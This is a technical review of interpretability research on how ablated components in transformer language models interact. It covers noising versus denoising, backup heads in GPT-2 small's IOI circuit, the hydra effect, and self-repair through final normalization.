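The number of terms roughly doubles with each extra edit. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit involves about 67 million terms, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Measuring a component's effect twice is enough to find how it depends on a given group. Its effect with the group already ablated, minus its effect in the intact model, equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to members of the group. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and use it to search for backup heads.

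### Interaction as curvature

Most layers of a real model bend smoothly instead of having a sharp cap. Suppose a researcher applies a fraction $s$ of one edit and a fraction $t$ of another, and let $Y(s,t)$ be the output. Then

$$I(a,b) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial s\,\partial t}\; ds\, dt$$

The integrand is the rate at which increasing one edit changes the effect of the other. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives this formula for ablations in two different layers. For two small changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ that enter the same component, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives the leading interaction term as $\delta_1^\top H\, \delta_2$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's input. The linear approximation for small edits leaves out product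 terms like this one.

Khemais looked for a rule that would predict the sign of an interaction from the two separate effects and found none. The interaction depends on what the earlier edit's change looks like after passing through the layers in between, and on how sensitive the later component is to a change in that direction, and neither can be determined from the separate effects.

Interactions between layers can also be large without being obvious in the total. In five small transformers trained on an artificial task, Khemais split the gap between a joint ablation's total effect and the sum of the direct effects into two parts. The part from ablating each layer separately had a median size of 0.31 logits, and the part from interaction between layers had a median size of 0.59. The whole gap had a median size of only 0.30 because the two parts often partly cancelled.

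### Noising, denoising and the bypass

The difference between noising and denoising is also an interaction, between the patched component $M$ and its bypass. The bypass consists of the stream that enters $M$'s block and, if $M$ is a head, the other heads of that block. Let $h$ and $r$ be the clean values of the component and the bypass, and $h'$ and $r'$ the corrupted ones. The two measurements are

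$$\text{noising} = Y(r,h) - Y(r,h'), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(r',h) - Y(r',h')$$

and their difference is

$$J = Y(r,h) - Y(r,h') - Y(r',h) + Y(r',h')$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore write the noising effect as the denoising effect plus $J$. As in the general definition, $J$ is the effect of restoring both the component and its bypass in the corrupted run, minus the sum of the effects of restoring each alone.

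Suppose the component and the bypass each supply 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the next layer caps their sum at 1. Denoising the component raises the output from 0 to 1, but noising it has no effect because the bypass alone reaches the cap, so $J$ is −1. If the next layer instead passes on only the excess over 1, denoising the component has no effect and noising it lowers the output from 1 to 0, so $J$ is +1. These are numerical versions of the OR and AND circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain why noising and denoising disagree.

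The decomposition comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here, the treatment is the change of prompt and the intermediate variable is the component. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) describes the corresponding term as the extent to which the effect through that variable depends on the treatment. In a transformer, this means a component's measured importance depends on the background prompt.

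### How large the interaction can be

Let $\delta_M = h - h'$ and $\delta_B = r - r'$ be the two displacements. The four runs in the formula for $J$ put the residual stream at the four corners of a parallelogram with these vectors as its sides. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$J = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |J| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert H \rVert$$

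Here $H$ is the Hessian of the output as a function of the stream that $M$ writes to, $\bar H$ is its average over the parallelogram, and the maximum is over the same region. The interaction can be large only if the component and the bypass both change a lot between the prompts and the later layers are strongly curved in between.

If the later layers are affine, meaning their output is a constant plus a linear function $w^\top z$ of the stream $z$, the curvature is zero. Moving the component's output by $\delta_M$ then changes the result by $w^\top \delta_M$ whether the bypass is clean or corrupted, so noising and denoising agree exactly. They also agree if either displacement is zero. The layer with a cap at 1 is affine below the cap and flat above it, which is why the additions of 0.2 didn't interact.

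Measurements from GPT-2 small fit this account. The three circuit heads in the last layer, which are followed only by one MLP block and the final normalization, have interactions between +0.002 and +0.021, though one of them, L11H10, has a large denoising effect of −0.849. The induction head L5H5, which is followed by six more layers, has an interaction of +1.062.

The bound is harder to use for prediction because it requires a value for the curvature. Khemais derived limits on two of the ingredients from a model's weights. For a normalization step followed by an MLP, the limit on curvature was 650 to 2,400 times the largest value found by sampling. A limit based on the weights alone was typically about 170,000 times too high for the response of one attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to a change at one earlier token. Both limits held in every test, but multiplying such factors across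 many layers would probably give a number too large to be informative.

### From near agreement to near independence

The choice between noising and denoising matters much more for some tasks than for others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by each method and compared the rankings. For subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between forms like "is" and "are", the rank correlation was 0.996, so either method would lead to the same conclusions. For IOI in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15, so the choice of method largely determines which heads look important.

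Most of the tested benchmark models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a known program into transformer weights, showed no interaction. Researchers use compiled models to check circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is already known, but a method that works on a model without interactions could still fail on one that has them.

The table shows averages over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs in GPT-2 small for one head from each group, measured in logit difference. A positive noising effect means ablating the head hurts performance on the task.

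| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction $J$ | Noising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
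| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 is the most important of the 144 heads by denoising but only the twelfth by noising. L9H6, another name mover, ranks third from last by noising. Ablating it in the clean run raises the logit difference by 0.473, even though restoring it in the corrupted run also raises the logit difference, by 1.085.

The name movers and most of the backups have negative interactions. Each contributes less when the rest of the model is working normally, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call backup compensation.

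The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Their denoising effects are close to zero, so nearly all of their noising effect is interaction. The corrupted prompts have no repeated name for these heads to detect. The names in these prompts are also resampled, so even if a restored signal reaches the name movers, the prompt usually has no "Mary" for them to copy. The S-inhibition heads depend on context in nearly the same way.

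The negative name movers hurt the task under both measures, but less in the clean run, where other heads partly oppose them.

The effect of denoising varies so much across prompts that, for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

### Two patched components

Two components ablated together can also interact with each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the cross-interaction and distinguish it from $J$. It is the drop in the logit difference from ablating both components, minus the sum of the drops from ablating each alone. *Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators Subject to Missing Not at Random* (2026) makes a similar distinction in statistics, separating the interaction between two intermediate variables from any term that involves the treatment. The joint effect of ablating a group of heads is the sum of the heads' denoising effects, their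 individual $J$ terms, and the cross-interactions of every subset of two or more heads.

The signs are easy to confuse because the same relationship between two components gives $J$ and the cross-interaction opposite signs. If either component can do the job alone, $J$ is negative, since restoring both recovers less than the sum of what restoring each recovers. The cross-interaction is positive, since removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each. If one component needs the other, both signs reverse.

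The S-inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 cross-interactions between the two sets are negative. The strongest, −0.503, is between L8H6 and L5H5. The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with both negative name movers. Ablating L8H6 reduces the harm that L10H7 does from 1.25 to 0.62, and the harm that L11H10 does from 0.83 to 0.41. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive $J$, but their cross-interactions with the four S-inhibition heads have opposite signs, so a single score per head can't distinguish them.

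$J$ can't identify backups either. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10) hardly respond to the loss of the name movers, yet their $J$ is clearly negative, which suggests that something else duplicates their work. L10H2, which does respond, has a $J$ of only −0.07 and a cross-interaction with the name movers of +0.26. The fourth head that resembles a name mover, L10H6, has a cross-interaction of +0.10. So the label "backup" covers both heads that overlap generally with the rest of the model and heads that become more important specifically when the name movers fail.

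### Ablating everything costs less than ablating the circuit

The largest cross-interaction in these experiments is between the IOI circuit and the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the circuit's 26 heads by patching in their values from the corrupted prompts, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads the same way, it fell by only 3.68. The full ablation reduced the logit difference less than the circuit ablation did on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

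Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. These heads therefore switch from favouring the right name to favouring the wrong one when the circuit is removed. Ablating the circuit alone lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and the cross-interaction is −2.52, so ablating both sets of heads lowers it by 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67, up to rounding.

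The 3.68 for the full ablation should be roughly the model's entire original preference for Mary over John. Only attention heads can carry the names to the last position, so with every head at its corrupted value, the output is the same as on the corrupted prompt, where nothing favors Mary over John. Ablating the circuit alone lowers the preference by about one logit more. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had reported a similar result for single connections, where knocking out the whole model did less damage on IOI than knocking out the circuit.

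### Which groups interact most

Erramilli used mean ablation to measure interactions between groups of heads in the same circuit. On one sentence template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the eight backup heads lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

The interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers was larger still. Averaged over eight combinations of wording and name order, removing the name movers changed the result by −0.304, and removing the negative ones changed it by +2.270. If these effects added, removing both would change it by +1.966, but the actual change was +0.136. The negative heads suppress names that other heads have already copied, so they have much less to suppress without the name movers. The interactions ranked in the same order in all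 eight conditions, and also when Erramilli set the outputs to zero instead. Pairwise interactions didn't account for everything, since a three-way interaction of 0.319 remained.

Erramilli tested which interactions matter for prediction by removing 239 subsets of these heads and predicting the results for subsets left out of the fitting. A model that simply added the three groups' effects explained 75% of the variance. Adding an interaction between the name movers and the negative heads raised this to 89%, while an interaction between the name movers and the backups raised it only to 77%. The backups matter most when all the name movers are missing, and many of the tested subsets left some name movers in place.

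Interactions also occur between MLP layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, more than the sum, so the two layers partly duplicate each other. Researchers had described most of the early MLPs in this circuit as a chain, each relying on the ones before it. A chain should give negative cross-interactions, where the joint effect is smaller than the sum, and MLP 0 does have them with each of the next three layers.

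### Other models and other edits

Evidence from newer models is more limited. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Khemais ablated one head and one MLP from different layers on three IOI examples. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the combined size of the separate effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in several medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The interactions in the other models were too small to interpret, according to the paper.

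When components are redundant, as with backup heads, ablating them together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect in the AlphaMed result was smaller than the sum, yet the paper takes it as a sign of redundancy. A smaller joint effect would be expected if the neurons depend on the heads, or if the first ablation leaves little behaviour to damage.

The choice of metric can produce interactions too. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), ablated groups of heads and measured the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities moved. For the top ten heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the individual effects for one type of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. The paper attributes the excess to dependencies between heads. But for small changes, KL divergence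 grows with the square of the change in logits. So if two ablations change the logits by the same amount in the same direction, and those changes add exactly, the joint KL divergence is twice the sum of the individual ones.

Additive edits can combine much more simply. Erramilli added vectors at eight layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, from layer 5 to layer 26, each pointing from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, and measured the model's preference for starting its reply with a refusal. A formula that only added up the layers' effects, with a correction for strength, predicted new combinations with an $R^2$ of 0.983. Adding a product term for each of the 28 pairs of layers raised the $R^2$ by less than 0.001. The edits may have been small enough for the linear approximation to hold. They were also all at the last token of the prompt, and the test covered only the first token of the reply,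 so the result doesn't show that effects on a whole reply would add up.

Whether an interaction appears also depends on what the researcher treats as a unit. Erramilli compiled a program that detects the letter A followed by B. An additive formula based on two separate facts, that the previous letter is A and that the current one is B, explained about half of the variance in the detector. The formula explained all of the variance once it included the product of the two facts. When the finished detector was treated as a unit of its own, the additive formula explained all of the variance without the product.

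### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues considered ways to remove the interaction $J$, but each obscures the role of some heads. Ranking heads by denoising removes $J$ by definition, but L5H5 is then the only one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name to rank in the top 26, even though the name movers can't work properly without the signal from those nine. Ranking by noising keeps all nine, but it drops the four backups that resemble name movers from places 4–12 to places 15–128.

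Changing the corrupted prompt can also nearly eliminate the interaction. When the researchers replaced tokens with comparable ones instead of using three unrelated names, noising and denoising gave almost the same ranking. But both methods now missed part of the mechanism, as all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including L5H5, which noising had ranked second.

They recommend reporting the interaction alongside the effect, as epidemiologists often do. To compute $J$, a researcher only needs to noise and denoise each component with the same pair of prompts. A large value indicates that the component's importance depends on the state of the rest of the model, so testing components one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. Researchers can't compute $J$ with mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, because the average output doesn't correspond to any actual prompt.

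This recommendation seems reasonable, since it takes little extra work and researchers might otherwise choose between two conflicting rankings without knowing that they conflict. They still need to ablate groups, because the $J$ of a backup like L10H2 can be close to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also caution that the signs are interpretable in the IOI circuit because its heads have distinct functions, which earlier experiments had established independently. In a model that spreads each function over many components, a single interaction could combine several relationships and be hard to interpret.

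## What is the hydra effect?

The hydra effect is a form of self-repair in which a later attention layer contributes more to the output after researchers ablate an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues observed it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it in 2023 after the monster of Greek myth that grows two heads for each one it loses. They concede the name is loose, since sometimes only one head grows in importance and the growth usually makes up for only part of the loss. Wang and colleagues had come across the same behaviour a year earlier in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of GPT-2 small. Both are early results on models that are now old.

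### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking their circuit for missing parts. Most of the circuit's groups contain several heads that do the same job, so there could have been more name movers than the three they knew about. They therefore ablated those three together and found the surprisingly small drop of 5%.

They used mean ablation, averaging over three-name prompts with the same sentence template. The average still indicates that the head is writing a name, but not which name. The later heads were therefore probably responding to the loss of "Mary" in particular, rather than to a missing output.

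To find out what had compensated for the loss, Wang and colleagues repeated their path-patching search with the name movers ablated. Several heads that had contributed only slightly before the ablation were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers pushed the output away from the right name less strongly, and one of them, L10H7, began to push it towards that name.

Wang and colleagues labelled a head as a backup if its effect after the ablation was above 2% and it didn't already belong to another group. They call this choice arbitrary and report that it makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. Eight heads qualified. Four resemble name movers, L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, L11H2 copies "John" more than the other name, and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

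Two of the eight heads, L9H0 and L9H7, can't have reacted to the ablation. They are in layer 9, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. All the heads in a layer read the same input, so ablating the name movers doesn't change the outputs of these two heads. It can only change how later parts of the model use those outputs. This fits the later finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that L9H0 has about the same effect with or without the name movers.

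The compensation has held up better than the list of heads. When Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They also fixed the heads that their own method had identified as backups at their clean outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond. Removing the name movers then did much more damage, which is direct evidence that changes in these heads' outputs account for much of the repair.

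Backup heads respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. After each removal, they ranked the remaining heads by how much each remaining head's ablation effect had grown. When the name movers were removed, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When a matched set was removed, it did so only about 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

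Backup heads also act when nothing has been ablated. Rushing and Nanda observed cases of them moving names in more general text. They account for only part of the compensation. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) compared each later head's direct effect before and after ablating the name movers, and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative name movers.

### Measuring every layer before and after an ablation

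McGrath and colleagues found the effect while trying to automate ablation studies, which led them to look at how a model's computation changes under repeated ablations. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements made for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the model has to supply "baseball".

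On each prompt they tracked one number, the logit of the token that the intact model ranks highest, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes shifts that affect all tokens equally, which have no influence on the probabilities. They compared the layers' direct effects on this number before and after an ablation:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer.
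2. Run it again with one layer's output at the last position replaced by that layer's output on another prompt from the dataset.
3. Record all the direct effects again.
4. Repeat with 15 different replacement prompts and average the results.

Ablating a layer can't change the outputs of earlier layers. The ablated layer's direct effect falls to about zero on average, because the replacement output, taken from another prompt, rarely favours the same token. Any later layer whose direct effect changes has responded to the ablation.

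McGrath and colleagues chose resample ablation because the replacement is always an output that the layer really produces, whereas a model trained without dropout does not normally receive a layer output of zero. Results varied widely between single replacements, so they averaged over several. Because the replacements came from the same dataset, the ablation may not remove what the factual prompts have in common, such as calling for a name or a place.

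### Why the result was a surprise

If a layer adds 2 to the top token's logit, ablating it should lower the logit by 2, or by more if later layers were relying on its output. McGrath and colleagues usually saw a smaller fall, so the later layers must have added more to that logit after losing part of their input. Direct and total effects also correlated poorly except in late layers, so removing a layer with a large direct effect didn't reliably lower the logit by much.

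The finding is also odd from an engineering point of view, because nobody ablates layers in a deployed model, so a capacity to withstand ablation seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward robustness. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent response to ablation is opposition that existed before it.

### The compensatory effect

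To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in direct effect over all the later layers. Let $D(a_l)$ and $D(m_l)$ be the direct effects of the attention and MLP blocks of layer $l$ in the clean run, and let $D'$ be the same quantities after an ablation of attention layer $k$. In a model with $L$ layers, the compensatory effect is

$$CE_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\big[D'(a_l) - D(a_l)\big] + \sum_{l=k}^{L}\big[D'(m_l) - D(m_l)\big]$$

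The MLP sum starts at $k$ because a layer's MLP block comes after its attention block. For an ablated MLP layer, both sums start at $k+1$. If the normalization scale stays fixed and the ablated layer's direct effect drops to zero, the logit changes by $-D(a_k) + CE_k$.

In a made-up example, attention layer 18 adds 2.0 to the logit. When layer 18 is ablated, attention layer 20's contribution rises from 0.3 to 1.1, and the later MLP layers' combined contribution rises from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0, and the later layers have restored 70% of the loss. The formula sums the changes in all later layers, so declines offset increases. If the ablation had also disrupted another later layer and lowered its contribution by 0.5, the compensatory effect would be 0.9, even though layer 20 and the MLPs had responded just as strongly.

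### Erasure and replacement in a toy model

The made-up case contains two different kinds of response, since layer 20 adds more than before while the MLP layers subtract less. McGrath and colleagues separate them with a model that has one input $u$, one component $x$ that normally equals $u$, and an output

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $f$ stands for everything downstream. They ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when a researcher sets $x$ to zero. One answer is erasure, $f = -x$, which always cancels whatever $x$ wrote. The other is replacement, in which $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$ and becomes $u$ otherwise. With $u = 3$, the two behave as follows.

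| Type of $f$ | State of the model | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | Intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure | $x$ ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | Intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Replacement | $x$ ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In both cases $f$ rises by 3, so the compensatory effect is the same. Telling them apart requires the values from the intact model. An erasing component starts negative and moves towards zero, while a replacing one starts near zero and becomes positive. Replacement also requires more of the network, because $f$ must have its own route to $u$ to supply the missing value, whereas erasure requires only $x$.

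If ablating $x$ changes nothing, then either $x$ has no net influence on the intact model's output (erasure), or $x$ supplies the entire answer in the intact model and something else replaces it after the ablation (replacement). McGrath and colleagues use the term self-repair only for replacement, but Rushing and Nanda also use it for a reduction in erasure (anti-erasure).

### What happened in the 7-billion-parameter model

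The real model showed both responses. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 increased substantially, while the direct effects of the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top token's logit, reduced it less.

They ablated each layer on every prompt in the full dataset, then fitted a straight line for each layer relating direct effect to compensatory effect. The relation is weak in early attention layers because they add almost nothing directly to the logit, even though removing them does a lot of damage. It is also weak in the last layers, because few layers come after them to compensate. The relation is strong in between and peaks at layer 23 of 32, where the line accounts for 92% of the variance.

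This figure measures how predictable the compensation is, not how complete it is. If later layers always restored 70% of what an ablation removed, direct effects of 1, 2 and 3 would produce compensation of 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1. The line would explain 100% of the variance, but the model would still lose 30% every time. The slope measures completeness, and it is below one at every layer past layer 13. McGrath and colleagues estimate that at middle layers, where the effects are strongest, later layers restore about 70% of the lost logit.

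The most regular compensation in the study, the 92% that the paper attributes to the hydra effect, seems to be mostly a reduction in erasure by MLP layers. In the paper's own breakdown, growth in later attention layers matters most when the ablated layer is relatively early. By layer 22 the MLP response is a much better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response is in the erasing MLP layers. The evidence that attention layers take over from each other comes from ablations of earlier layers, where the fit is looser.

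### Did dropout cause it?

Wang and colleagues had hypothesized that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. A model trained this way has to make good predictions with parts missing, so it could well learn to use other parts in their place. The researchers also asked whether similar compensation would appear outside the one case they had studied.

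The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. It still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does rule out dropout as a general explanation, but dropout could still have strengthened the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. The two studies differ in model size, task and the size of the part removed, so comparing their numbers can't show how much dropout contributed.

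Other evidence on this point is thin. In a forum discussion of GPT-Neo, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small and was reportedly trained without dropout, Arora, in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, also gives dropout as the likely source of backup heads. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the IOI paper, replied that models without dropout seem to compensate too, but less. Conmy had tested four induction heads in layer 6 of GPT-Neo on repeated random sequences. Ablating one of them, L6H1, made the model's predictions worse. Ablating the other three made predictions better when L6H1 was intact, but worse when it had already been ablated.

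These four heads are in the same layer, so removing L6H1 can't have changed the outputs of the other three. Later layers must have used those outputs differently, as Conmy also guessed. This is compensation without a hydra effect, because no attention head had to increase its output.

McDougall and colleagues found that some heads in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, suppress copied tokens as GPT-2's negative name movers do, but more weakly. The lack of dropout may not explain the weaker suppression, because Pythia also uses separate matrices for reading in tokens and predicting them, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both.

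*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points in the opposite direction. The researchers measured how the outputs of neighbouring layers line up on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to cancel part of what the layer just before it wrote. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, and the researchers tentatively suggest that the dropout in those two designs is the reason. If so, dropout would discourage one kind of opposition between layers, but the seven families differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this.

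### What the layer ablations couldn't show

An attention layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' direct effects, so an increase at layer 20 could come from one head or from several growing while others shrink. McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether the same heads compensate on different prompts, or what in the residual stream those heads respond to. Removing an entire layer is also a large disturbance, and a smaller edit might have produced a cleaner response or none. Rushing and Nanda later ablated single heads on general text in several model families and found that compensation still occurred and was still noisy.

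Factual recall from short prompts is a small part of what a language model does, and McGrath and colleagues list the rest of the training distribution and the role of sequence length as open questions. One model is also a narrow sample, but Gong and colleagues have since looked for backup heads in eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families. They started from incomplete circuits and added the heads whose effects grew most after an ablation. In all eight models, this completed the circuit better than adding the same number of random heads. This result suggests that backup heads are common, but not that they restore as much as 70% of the loss.

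All the measurements also concern the logit of a single token. Because the normalization scale is fixed, they leave out any compensation from normalization itself. Most attention layers' direct effects stay the same, but these layers may still have responded to the ablation by changing their outputs in directions that don't affect the top token. When layer 20 compensates for layer 18, it may replace only the push towards "baseball", or it may also replace information about Honus Wagner that layer 18 would have passed on to later layers. McGrath and colleagues note that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers at once.

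## By what mechanisms do later layers compensate, and how fully?

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text used to train the Pythia models. They traced part of the resulting compensation to the final normalization step and part to small groups of neurons.

### Measuring the repair of one head

The measure compares two changes that an ablation causes, both for the logit of the correct next token:

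$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

In one example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the actual change minus the change expected from the direct effect alone, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the rest of the model did not respond, the logit would fall by the full 0.5 and self-repair would be zero.

If later components had relied on the head, the logit might fall by 0.8 instead, and the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. A negative value can also mean repair if the head normally lowers the correct logit. Removing a head with a direct effect of −0.5 should raise the logit by 0.5, so if it rises by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3 of the suppression.

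They used resample ablation, replacing outputs with ones from unrelated text. The replacements usually had a direct effect near zero, so the change in direct effect was close to the original value with the sign reversed. They computed direct effects using the normalization scale from the clean run and, like McGrath and colleagues, measured each logit relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

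Rushing and Nanda studied several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, along with Llama-7B. They used a million tokens for most of the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments and fewer for Llama. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so much of the analysis uses only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Those results therefore describe heads where their direct effects are strongest, not on typical tokens.

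### Partial, uneven and sometimes more than complete

For many heads in the later layers, subsequent parts of the models compensated when the head was ablated, but on average ablation still lowered the correct token's logit. The amount of repair varied so much between heads that Rushing and Nanda reject any general rule, such as that later components always restore 70% of a late head's direct effect.

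The amount of repair also varied from token to token for the same head. Across 5,000 tokens in Pythia-410M, the repair for two heads that showed it on average (L22H11 and L20H6) ranged from tiny to larger than the head's whole direct effect. When it was larger, removing a helpful head raised the correct logit.

Rushing and Nanda expected ablating a single head to give cleaner results than ablating a layer. But for some heads, including L20H14, the direct effect hardly predicted the change in the logit. They suggest that later parts of the model may almost fully compensate for the loss of L20H14's direct effect. The choice of replacement output probably accounts for some of the scatter, since the Chinchilla results also varied widely from one replacement to another.

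In Pythia-1B, heads in the last layer also showed repair, although no attention or MLP block receives their output. Only the final normalization comes after them, so this result pointed to normalization as an unexpected repair mechanism.

### How normalization raises the remaining logits

Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $\sigma$ its normalization scale, and $w$ the direction that the model reads off as the correct token's logit. The clean logit is $\ell = r \cdot w / \sigma$. Suppose an ablation in the last layer changes the head's output by $\Delta h$ and the scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. The new logit is

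$$\ell' = \frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot w}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\frac{r \cdot w}{\sigma} + \frac{\Delta h \cdot w}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\ell + \Delta DE)$$

because $\Delta h \cdot w / \sigma$ is the change in direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the clean logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta DE$$

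The first term is the change in the rest of the model's contribution to the logit. The second is the lost direct effect at the new scale.

If the clean logit is 10, the scale ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02 and the direct effect changes by −0.5, then the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale repairs 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect.

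The repair is large because the 2% applies to the whole logit, not just the head's share, so it depends heavily on the token. With a clean logit of 3 and everything else the same, the logit falls by 0.45 and the repair is only 0.05. If the clean logit is 10 but the head contributes only 0.1, ablating the head raises the logit by about 0.1. Normalization alone can therefore produce both the variation between tokens and the overshooting.

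Apart from a fixed bias in some models, a change in the final scale multiplies every logit by the same factor. This kind of repair can therefore widen the right answer's lead over another token after an ablation has reduced it, but if the ablation has put the wrong answer ahead, rescaling increases the wrong answer's lead instead.

### Why removing a head shortens the stream

The scale is proportional to the length of the residual stream, so the ratio is above one when an ablation shortens the stream. Components often write in similar directions, particularly on tokens where several of them predict the same word. Removing a component's output shortens the stream if that output points partly along it. Replacing the output with one from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length, because the replacement is unlikely to point the same way.

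For instance, suppose the stream has length 1 and the head's output has length 0.1, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the stream. Setting the output to zero gives a squared length of

$$1 - 2(0.1)(0.25) + 0.1^2 = 0.96$$

which is a length of 0.98 and a scale ratio of 1.02. If the replacement is instead an equally long output perpendicular to both the stream and the old output, the squared length is 0.97 and the ratio is about 1.015. Under resample ablation the replacement adds back some length, while zero ablation adds back none.

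Rushing and Nanda's measurements fit this. Among the 2% of tokens where L11H2 in Pythia-160M had its highest direct effect, the ratio was above one for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a last-layer head in that model reduced the residual stream's norm by around 5%. In the example with a logit of 10 and a direct effect of 0.5, a 5% reduction would make up the whole loss. For one last-layer head, zero ablation raised the correct logit even on tokens where the head's direct effect had been positive.

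Zero ablation doesn't always distort the scale this much. For one late head in GPT-2 small, all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

### The estimate of 30%

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization compensates for an average of around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect in many layers of most models. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalization. For each token, they divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0% and 100%, then averaged across tokens.

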